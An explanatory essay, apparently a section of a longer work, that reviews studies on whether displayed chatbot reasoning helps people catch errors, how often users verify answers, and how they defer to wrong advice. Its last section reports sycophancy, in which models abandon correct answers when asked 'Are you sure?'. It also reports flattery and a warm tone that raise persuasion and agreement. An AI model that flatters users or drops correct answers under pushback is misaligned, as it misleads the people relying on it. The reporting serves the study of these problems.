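Readers also reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded more confident. The researchers gave each piece of reasoning a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such as "might" to "definitely". Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These figures seem to include errors reported in sound reasoning, since they average well below the detection rate for the three kinds of flawed reasoning. Confident wording may therefore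 have led readers to raise fewer false alarms as well as to miss more mistakes. It had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

Readers can find mistakes reliably under favourable conditions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Each person saw the same problem solved in six formats. Some of the solutions contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a claim that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. With plain step-by-step reasoning, readers identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of the correct versions.

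The format that most people preferred gave a plan and then carried it out. With that format, people found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of the correct versions. Each percentage is based on a few dozen judgements at most, so the ranking of formats is uncertain. Seeing the same problem solved six ways may also have helped people spot the errors.

These readers did well because everything they needed was in front of them. The household could likewise find a wrong division in the heat pump table, but not an unsuitable seasonal performance figure.

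### False trust

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues tested readers who mostly could not work out the answers themselves. It had five groups of 25 people, all of whom saw DeepSeek R1's answers. The first group saw no explanation, the second saw the model's full reasoning, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth read an argument, written afterwards by another model, that each answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments both for and against each answer. Everyone judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

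The researchers' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| What readers saw | Judgements that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | about 53% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 76.0% | about 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 64.6% | about 52% | 43.6% |
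| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | about 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | about 47% | 40.9% |

The column for wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the two columns before it, because half the answers were wrong. The paper also reports this share directly, and its figures differ from the calculated ones by at most about one percentage point.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase false trust. This fits poorly with their results, because false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They suggest that this group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the other groups had the same kind of participants.

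In this sample, full reasoning and one-sided arguments both made people accept more answers, mostly when the answer was right. Compared with the answer-only group, readers of the full reasoning accepted 15 points more of the right answers and about 2 points more of the wrong ones. For readers of the one-sided argument, the increases were 14 and 5 points.

With about 200 judgements per group, chance alone could easily produce a 5-point gap in accuracy between two groups, so none of these differences is reliable. The experiment can't show that any format is better than another, or even that reasoning helps.

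It also recorded whether people found the explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, although the model that wrote those arguments had not produced the answers. They said yes for 56.5% of the full reasoning explanations, which came from the model that had produced the answers.

When readers found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Feeling that they understood an answer was weak evidence that it was right, but reasoning that was hard to follow may have been a useful warning here, since most of those answers were wrong.

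### If the chatbot is usually right

False trust depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. Let a be the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, r the share of right answers that readers accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then:

- false trust = (1 − a)w ÷ [ar + (1 − a)w]
- share of readers' judgements that are correct = ar + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Readers of the full reasoning accepted 76% of right answers and about 55% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same while the chatbot became more accurate, the results would be:

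| Chatbot's answers that are right | False trust | Readers' judgements that are correct | Correct judgements from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 15% | 70% | 80% |
| 95% | 3.7% | 74% | 95% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 76% | 99% |

At 95% accuracy, the readers' judgements would reduce false trust only from 5%, the rate if they accepted every answer, to 3.7%. They would also reject almost a quarter of the right answers, so only 74% of their judgements would be correct, against 95% if they accepted everything unread. Above an accuracy of about 65%, these readers would make more correct judgements by accepting everything.

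This comparison counts every mistake as equally bad. But the household might lose thousands by accepting wrong advice, while doubting correct advice might only lead to a phone call. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, these readers would doubt 250 of every 1,000 answers, including 22 of the 50 wrong ones. Checking all 250 would therefore catch 22 mistakes and miss 28. Checking 250 answers at random would catch about 12, so the readers' doubts would be useful if they led to a check.

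The acceptance rates would probably change, however. People who find that a chatbot is nearly always right are likely to accept more of what it says, including its mistakes. A better chatbot also stops getting the easy questions wrong, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, such as an outdated grant rule in an otherwise correct calculation. Both changes would raise w. But the household can ask follow-up questions and look at its gas bill, which the participants could not do. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

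### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Participants in the exam experiment had to call each answer right or wrong, but in ordinary life a person can also decide they don't know enough to have an opinion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI advice affects that decision in five experiments with 3,132 people.

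All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that the model nearly always got wrong. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

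The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer:

| Experiment | People | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appears automatically) | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With AI available and no money at stake, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. They answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% without AI, so some gave up answers they would have got right. Yet their average confidence, measured in the second experiment on a scale from 0 to 100, was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it.

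In the third experiment, money raised the share of questions people declined by roughly similar amounts with and without AI. The researchers had expected a smaller increase with AI. When money was at stake, people also asked for advice less often, and those with access to AI gave more correct answers. They could therefore rely more on their own judgement when they had a reason to, although 10 cents a question was far too little to undo the effect of the AI.

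Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to replace "I don't know" with its answer. The experiments didn't test whether people would give up their doubts as readily if they knew how unreliable this model was on such questions. They also provide no direct evidence about long reasoning, since the model was told to answer briefly.

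The effect still matters for the household. Before using the chatbot, the household would have said it didn't know whether a heat pump would pay for itself. Now it has a payback figure of 45 years. If the heat pump's seasonal performance in that house is unknown, "we don't know yet" might still be the better answer, but people are less likely to think of it after seeing the table.

### The argument against showing reasoning as an explanation

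Lack and colleagues argue that chatbots should not present reasoning to users as an explanation of their answers, and that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking for such explanations. They are concerned about how the displayed text affects readers, and do not object to models reasoning before they answer.

One argument is that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking, so readers come to see the system as something that can reason. That alone does not make them defer to it, just as being able to reason does not qualify a person to calculate a dose of medicine. Readers defer when the system also seems to know more than they do, a belief encouraged by decades of publicity about machines outperforming people. The chatbot's reasons may then replace the reader's own weighing of the evidence, when they should only add to it. In one study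 of clinicians that Lack and colleagues describe, some participants saw explanations that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that the model must know something they didn't.

Readers who think a chatbot understands what it says may also expect that if it does one task well, it will do others well. A person who can explain heating costs clearly probably understands tariffs too, but a chatbot may divide correctly and still use the wrong tariff.

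Lack and colleagues add that more faithful reasoning would not solve the problem, because a model could describe exactly how it reached a wrong answer and still persuade the reader. They compare AI with medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing precisely how they work, because trials have shown that they help particular patients. Likewise, they argue, users should base their trust in a chatbot on measured results on questions like theirs, which its account of its own reasoning can't replace. Lack and colleagues would accept displayed reasoning as an explanation only if it proved faithful and useful and helped people reject wrong answers.

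They argue from earlier studies and report no new experiment. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct support for the first step. In the study, 234 people described personal problems to a chatbot running on GPT-4o. For one group, the chatbot displayed a "thinking" message for five seconds before its suggestion, stating that it aimed to give expert guidance based on reliable evidence. Another group saw no such message. The chatbot had the same instructions for writing suggestions in both groups.

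The group that saw the message rated the chatbot an average of 71.6 for understanding and trust on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 61.7 in the group that saw none. One participant took the message as confirmation that the advice rested on reliable sources, although it only described an intention and contained no reasoning that anyone could have checked. Ratings of the chatbot's competence did not differ clearly between the groups. The researchers measured impressions and did not test whether people accepted more bad advice.

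The test that Lack and colleagues propose gives a poor result for displayed reasoning in the exam experiment, where people who saw the full reasoning accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer. But the test counts only one kind of mistake, accepting a wrong answer. People who saw the reasoning accepted more of the right answers, and rejecting good advice about heating or health can also cause harm.

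### The case for showing it

If the chatbot had replied only "keep the boiler", the household would not have known to ask an installer whether a seasonal performance of 3.0 suits the house. The reasoning gives them a list of things to check, even if it is poor evidence that the answer is right. The exam experiment could not measure this benefit because the researchers chose problems that participants would be unable to verify, so it shows how reasoning affects people who can read it but not check it.

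The experiment by Lim and colleagues is closer to the other situation, in which readers have what they need to test each step. Their participants found most of the planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also reports a benefit from giving people something specific to examine. People made 12% more appropriate switches when an explanation referred to particular evidence in the question.

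Explanations can also help someone predict what a model would do in a slightly different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar patient, once with its explanation and once without. The researchers measured the benefit as:

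share of possible improvement = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raised the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 85% would achieve 25% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' explanations achieved between 11% and 37%. So if a chatbot gives the seasonal performance as the reason for its advice, that is some evidence that a different value would change the advice.

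However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled every predictor into giving the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The predictors were also models, so the study doesn't show that people would benefit as much from the explanations.

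People also respond differently to the same display. In a small test described in *ReTrace* (2025), most participants trusted the answer more because they could follow how it was reached, but some doubted it more after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitation in the reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation much affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

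The two sides disagree more about how readers will use the reasoning than about the evidence. Hiding the reasoning would protect readers who take a tidy page as proof, but it would also remove figures that more careful readers could check. A chatbot could serve both groups by listing the inputs that most affect the result and leaving out phrases that imitate a person thinking, though none of these studies tested that format.

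### Arguments for and against the same answer

In Goldman's account, a novice who listens to two rival experts can at least hear what each finds wrong with the other's case. A chatbot can imitate this by arguing both sides. In the exam experiment, people who read such two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers, about 47%, and had the lowest false trust. But they also accepted fewer right answers, so their judgements were correct exactly as often as those of people who read the full reasoning.

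If the same acceptance rates held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, false trust would be 3.5% among readers given a case against every answer, compared with 3.7% among readers of the full reasoning. But they would judge only 67% of answers correctly, compared with 74% for readers of the full reasoning. Giving readers a case against every answer is most useful when many of the answers are wrong.

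In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement. They chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words.

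The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison experiment, a single adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time. The share there fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Groups of people who read a debate and then voted, with their votes weighted, did best. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The group started below 50% because many participants began with a false belief about the topic, so accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing. The single-adviser group started at about 50%, so it could not have gained in this way. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that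 increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study, had similar results. It recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and compared 448 debates with 448 sessions in which a single AI adviser argued for an answer chosen at random. People judged the claims more accurately after debates, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The improvement was greatest for those who already held mainstream views. Other experiments have had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate has helped most consistently when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

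The single advisers in both studies argued for the wrong answer half the time, far more often than a household would expect from a current chatbot. The comparisons show that two opposing arguments are better than one argument for a randomly chosen side, but not that a debate is better than an ordinary answer from a chatbot that tries to be right and usually is.

If the household asked for the strongest case for the heat pump alongside the case for the boiler, the two arguments might well use different values for the heat pump's seasonal performance. A reader with no training in heating could then see that the figure is disputed, which the original table did not show, but could not tell which value was correct. If the household had never mentioned its gas cooker, both arguments could also leave out the gas standing charge.

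## When people check and when they do not

The household could learn from two opposing arguments that the heat pump's seasonal performance is disputed, but someone would still have to look up the figure or ask an installer to settle it. Whether people check seems to depend more on the person than on the chatbot's answer.

### What people say and what they do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, compared what people said about their checking with a record of what they did. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which South American country has the most diverse plant life after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, with links to sources. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened a Google search,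 or use any other website or chatbot. They had agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the address of every page they opened.

At the end, the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. The table sets those answers beside the number of questions for which each person opened an ordinary website, meaning anything other than a chatbot or an AI-generated summary:

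| | Always | Sometimes | Never, or no mention of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people said about checking | 33 | 115 | 51 |
| How often they opened an ordinary website | 82 | 54 | 63 |

Most people said they checked when they had a reason to, typically because an answer sounded wrong. Yet nearly three-quarters opened an ordinary website either for all six questions or for none. The comparison is rough because nobody asked participants how often they had checked, and some who opened no ordinary website consulted another AI tool instead. But 28% opened no outside source.

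People were about as likely to look up a chatbot's right answers as its wrong ones, so their sense that an answer sounded wrong didn't lead them to check the mistakes more often. They opened ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. That belief helped them reject wrong answers but also made them reject right ones.

Trust in chatbots predicted checking better than anything else the researchers measured. People with high trust opened fewer outside sources and sent the chatbot more messages, in effect using the chatbot to check itself. Low trust may have led people to check, but checking may also have lowered their trust, because the researchers measured trust after the task. Someone who looked up the answers and found three of them wrong may then have reported less trust.

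People probably check less in ordinary life than they did in this study. The participants knew an extension was recording them, earned a small bonus for right answers and had a search button on every page. Most of those who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may also be unusual.

### A friendly tone and a second opinion

Half of the participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same facts as the neutral version but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further. The tone made no clear difference to how often people checked, but when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person picked its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one.

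Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth sways people when their sources conflict and they are unsure. However, the estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, with the odds of agreement about 1.9 times as high, and it only just missed statistical significance. The warm tone may simply have made people agree more with whatever the chatbot said. It also didn't clearly lower their accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, where people who rejected its answer still had to find the right one among three remaining options.

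People who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, got more questions right, but people who opened a larger number of ordinary websites did not. This is surprising, since the standard advice for checking a chatbot is to search the web.

The questions are part of the explanation. The researchers looked for questions on which web pages disagree, and they took each of the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search result. On the plant question, the right answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which a Wikipedia page also ranked higher. Many participants said they chose an answer because several sources agreed on it, and Yazan and colleagues think one page agreeing with the chatbot was often enough for them. A household looking up its electricity tariff would be less likely to have this problem, because the supplier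 publishes a single figure.

The result is also only weak evidence that asking a second chatbot helps. People who generally consulted more AI tools were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion rather than from the opinion itself. Those who consulted more AI tools were more likely to accept the first chatbot's right answers, but not clearly less likely to be misled by its wrong ones. The extension recorded which tools people opened but not what those tools answered, so nobody knows how often the second AI repeated the first one's mistake.

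### Questioning the chatbot in real conversations

People can question a chatbot's answer without leaving the conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports how often they did so in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from WildChat and ShareChat. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted the replies into three groups: those that asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?", those that disputed or corrected the answer, and those that continued the conversation without doing either.

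Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the qualifying pairs (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). One person reviewed a sample of the replies the model had labelled as questioning and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels. Nobody measured how many such replies the model missed, so the real share could be higher.

Questioning was unevenly spread across conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned the chatbot's answers in more than 70% of those exchanges. Conversations that opened with a request for technical help or information were more than twice as likely to be in this group as those that opened with a writing task.

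A user who had questioned one answer was about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next than a user who had not. But this gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared exchanges within the same conversation. Questioning one answer therefore does little to make a user question the next. Some conversations contain a lot of questioning throughout, perhaps because the user is sceptical or the chatbot keeps making mistakes.

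The features of an answer barely predicted how the user would respond. Predictions based on features such as hedging, links and disclaimers had an AUROC of 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on the topic, the kind of request and the position in the conversation were only a little better, at 0.592. Users were slightly more likely to ask for confirmation after an answer that expressed uncertainty. They were also more likely to question answers that contained a web address, but this doesn't show that links prompt checking, because a sceptical user may have asked for the links.

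Most answers gave users little help in checking them. The researchers found language that appeals to an authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of the answers and a web address in 1.33%. "According to the energy regulator, the average tariff is 0.25" sounds sourced, but a household would still have to find the regulator's figure to check it.

Both percentages need correcting. In a small sample the researchers read by hand, about a third of the detected appeals to authority were false alarms, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The published records are also missing some links that users could see. Perplexity builds its product around citing web pages, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address. Users therefore probably saw a smaller gap between naming an authority and linking to it than the records show.

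The records also leave out nearly everything people do outside the conversation. Suppose the household phones an installer about the seasonal performance and then asks the chatbot about radiators. The exchange counts as acceptance, even though the household has checked the answer. If the household tells the chatbot that the installer expects 3.6, the exchange counts as a dispute. If the household never writes again, the exchange isn't counted, because the researchers included only answers that got a reply.

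Typing "Are you sure?" counts as questioning, but it is an inside check, which only returns the question to the chatbot that produced the answer. An outside check tests the answer against something from outside the conversation, such as a gas bill or an installer's measurement. The 28.7% figure for questioning mixes inside checks with objections and leaves out most outside checks, so it does not measure the share of answers that people verify.

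In Yazan and colleagues' browser experiment, about 60% of participants never messaged the chatbot, but 68% opened at least one ordinary website. Most participants would have seemed to check nothing to someone reading only the chats.

### Long conversations and finished documents

For *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 of its users' conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. A model marked which of 11 behaviours each conversation contained. Anthropic regards these behaviours, such as clarifying a goal, checking facts and asking Claude to explain its reasoning, as signs of skilled use.

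In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier answers to refine the result. They questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in these conversations as in the others and pointed out missing context four times as often.

This does not show that refining an answer makes people more critical. A conversation counted as including questioning if the user questioned an answer even once, and people who refine an answer usually send more messages, which gives them more chances to question it. People who care about the result may also be more inclined to do both. Anthropic itself warns that the relationships are correlations.

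In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users directed this work more closely than other work but evaluated it less:

| What users did | Difference when Claude produced a document, code or tool |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Refined the result over several exchanges | +9.7 points |
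| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 points |

These users refined their results more often than others but questioned them less, possibly because work that looks finished seems to need no more checking. If the household asked for a printable comparison of the two heating systems, it might work on the layout and never ask where the seasonal performance figure of 3.0 came from.

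But Anthropic offers other explanations. Factual accuracy matters less for some of these products, such as the design of an app's screens. People may also test the products elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The differences are small, and the users were probably early adopters who were already comfortable with AI.

### Following a chatbot that is wrong

None of these records can show whether people would have done better without the chatbot. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants that compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not. The experiments used puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 together, and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 0.10, but it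 costs 0.05.

Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short and confident explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved, counting those on which they had access to the chatbot but did not use it:

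| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people with access to a chatbot did 25 points better than people without one when it was right and 14 points worse when it was wrong (15 in the paper's summary). When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though it was wrong about half the time.

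Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one operation but still directs the reasoning. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were more likely to solve the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong.

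The experiments recorded people's answers but not their thoughts, so "surrender" is hard to establish. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people are tempted to give to these puzzles on their own. People without a chatbot got more than half of their answers wrong, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer might have given it anyway. Someone who first thought of 0.10 and then saw the chatbot give the same answer had a mistake confirmed rather than giving up on thinking. The drop of 14 points is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%, although it understates the harm to people who consulted the chatbot.

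The basic pattern has held under other conditions. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy both with and without the chatbot, but it didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, which used another model, people again gave fewer right answers and were more confident.

### When it is reasonable to defer

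Following a chatbot without working through the problem can be a sensible choice. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because it may be reasonable to defer to a statistically better system. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article based on interviews with them, likewise describes deferring to AI as potentially rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

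Their own results support this. If the chatbot is right on a share a of the puzzles and people behave as they did in the first experiment, then:

accuracy with access to the chatbot = a × 71.0% + (1 − a) × 31.5%

People with access to the chatbot would solve more than the 45.8% of puzzles they managed alone whenever its accuracy is above about 36%. Even the deliberately unreliable chatbot in the experiment helped people solve slightly more puzzles on average. If it had been right 95% of the time, they would have solved about 69%, while someone who copied every answer would have solved 95%. With a chatbot that accurate, people would miss far more puzzles by not consulting it than by following its mistakes.

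Participants in the first two experiments also had no reason to expect a chatbot to be wrong half the time, since a current chatbot would rarely fail such short puzzles unless it had hidden instructions to do so. Marcoccia and colleagues see this as a general problem for research on reliance. Following AI advice is usually rational, so it is hard to tell whether a person who follows it has delegated sensibly or stopped thinking.

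The experiments show that an unreliable chatbot can mislead people who expect it to be reliable. This matters to the household because it doesn't know how often chatbots are right about heat pumps, and a mistake would be expensive.

### What makes people more careful

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, about half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become more selective rather than simply more distrustful of the chatbot.

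Compared with having no chatbot, wrong advice still lowered puzzle accuracy by about 19 percentage points with pay and feedback and 12 points without. Pay and feedback raised accuracy without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, but people given both solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the chatbot was wrong. They may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they worked harder and knew the right ones, which would not help a household that lacks the knowledge to work out the answer.

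The experiment can't show whether the pay or the feedback made the difference, but other experiments have tested them separately. Marcoccia and colleagues put 10 cents at stake on each of their six film questions, without telling people whether their answers were right. The table covers the two experiments with stakes in which people chose whether to ask for the advice:

| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
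|---|---|---|
| Times people asked for advice, second experiment | 5.44 of 6 | 4.93 of 6 |
| Times people asked for advice, third experiment | 5.27 of 6 | 4.53 of 6 |
| Answers right with AI available, second experiment | 10% | 17% |
| Answers right with AI available, third experiment | 11% | 16% |

Financial stakes alone made people a little more careful, but they still asked for advice on most questions. Larger sums might have a larger effect, but someone who badly wants to be right may still not know which answers to doubt.

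Feedback supplies some of that information. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested it by giving people 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the first four conversations, some people had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. The researchers then measured how often the assistant persuaded people in the fifth:

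| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the right answer | 38% | 48% |

People who were told the correct answers learned to resist the unreliable assistant, which was wrong in all four of their conversations with it. People who got no such feedback could not tell it apart from the more reliable assistant. The gap between 38% and 48% does not show that they preferred the unreliable one, because the two assistants were statistically about equally persuasive.

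Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on a good assistant from the beginning and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate experiment with feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Flattery was the tactic that correlated most strongly with success, so manner seemed to matter, as it did with the warm chatbot.

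A good record can also make people more likely to believe a wrong answer. In the first experiment, assistants that had been right in four conversations in a row could still talk people into a false answer in the fifth. Someone who uses a current chatbot every day is in a similar position. Most of its answers are right, so the user has reason to trust it and is more likely to believe its rare mistakes. The comparison has limits, because the assistants in the experiment were told to win an argument, whereas an ordinary chatbot normally tries to give the right answer.

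The household gets little feedback on the heat pump question. It can check the gas tariff against a bill, but this does little to show whether 3.0 is a good estimate of the pump's performance. If it keeps the boiler, it may never find out what the pump would have cost to run.

Seeing a chatbot make mistakes has a measurable but modest effect on how much people rely on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly.

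| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at the success rate they had seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is 50 cents multiplied by the share of attempts that succeeded. From the top row to the bottom, the expected reward falls by 20 cents but the average bid falls by only 6. People had seen a summary of the tool's success rate, so they weren't relying on memory. But they had to write the instructions themselves, which may have made them expect a different rate.

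Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems less predictable. They found no clear difference. The experiment measured how willing people were to use the tool, so it can't show whether people who catch a chatbot in one mistake then look for others.

There is even less evidence on training. Wharton Executive Education recommends teaching people to recognise when they are surrendering their judgement, but none of these experiments tested a course. Anthropic advises users to tell Claude at the start to challenge their assumptions or say what it is unsure of. Users gave Claude instructions about how to interact with them in only 30% of the conversations Anthropic studied, and the study did not test whether such instructions help.

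The closest evidence comes from the browser experiment, where Yazan and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with terms such as "hallucination", "token" and "large language model". People who knew these terms better didn't check more often, but they got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing how chatbots work may help people weigh the conflicting sources they find, even if it doesn't prompt them to look. But people who know these terms may also differ from others in many other ways, so teaching them might not produce the same benefit.

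## Asking a chatbot to check the answer

A household that doubts the heat pump answer can also ask a chatbot to check it. It can ask "Are you sure?" in the same conversation, ask the original question again in a new one, compare several answers, or try another company's chatbot. The more a check shares with the original answer, the more of that answer's mistakes it is likely to repeat. A reply in the same conversation builds on everything already in it. New conversations remove that text but use the same model. Another company's model was trained differently, though it probably learned from much of the same writing.

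### "Are you sure?"

When a user asks "Are you sure?", the chatbot may correct a mistake, or it may abandon a right answer because the user seems to doubt it. Abandoning a right answer this way is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or praise them at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research that traced such changes to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. It also cites a 2023 experiment by Laban and others in which asking only "Are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found much lower rates in a different test, where "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers and false claims from users changed 15–34%.

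These rates do not show whether asking helps, because they count corrections and new mistakes together. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted them separately. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and a scripted user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model could then write a reply before giving its final answer. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrected and k the share of right answers that it abandoned, then:

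change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 96 tokens | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
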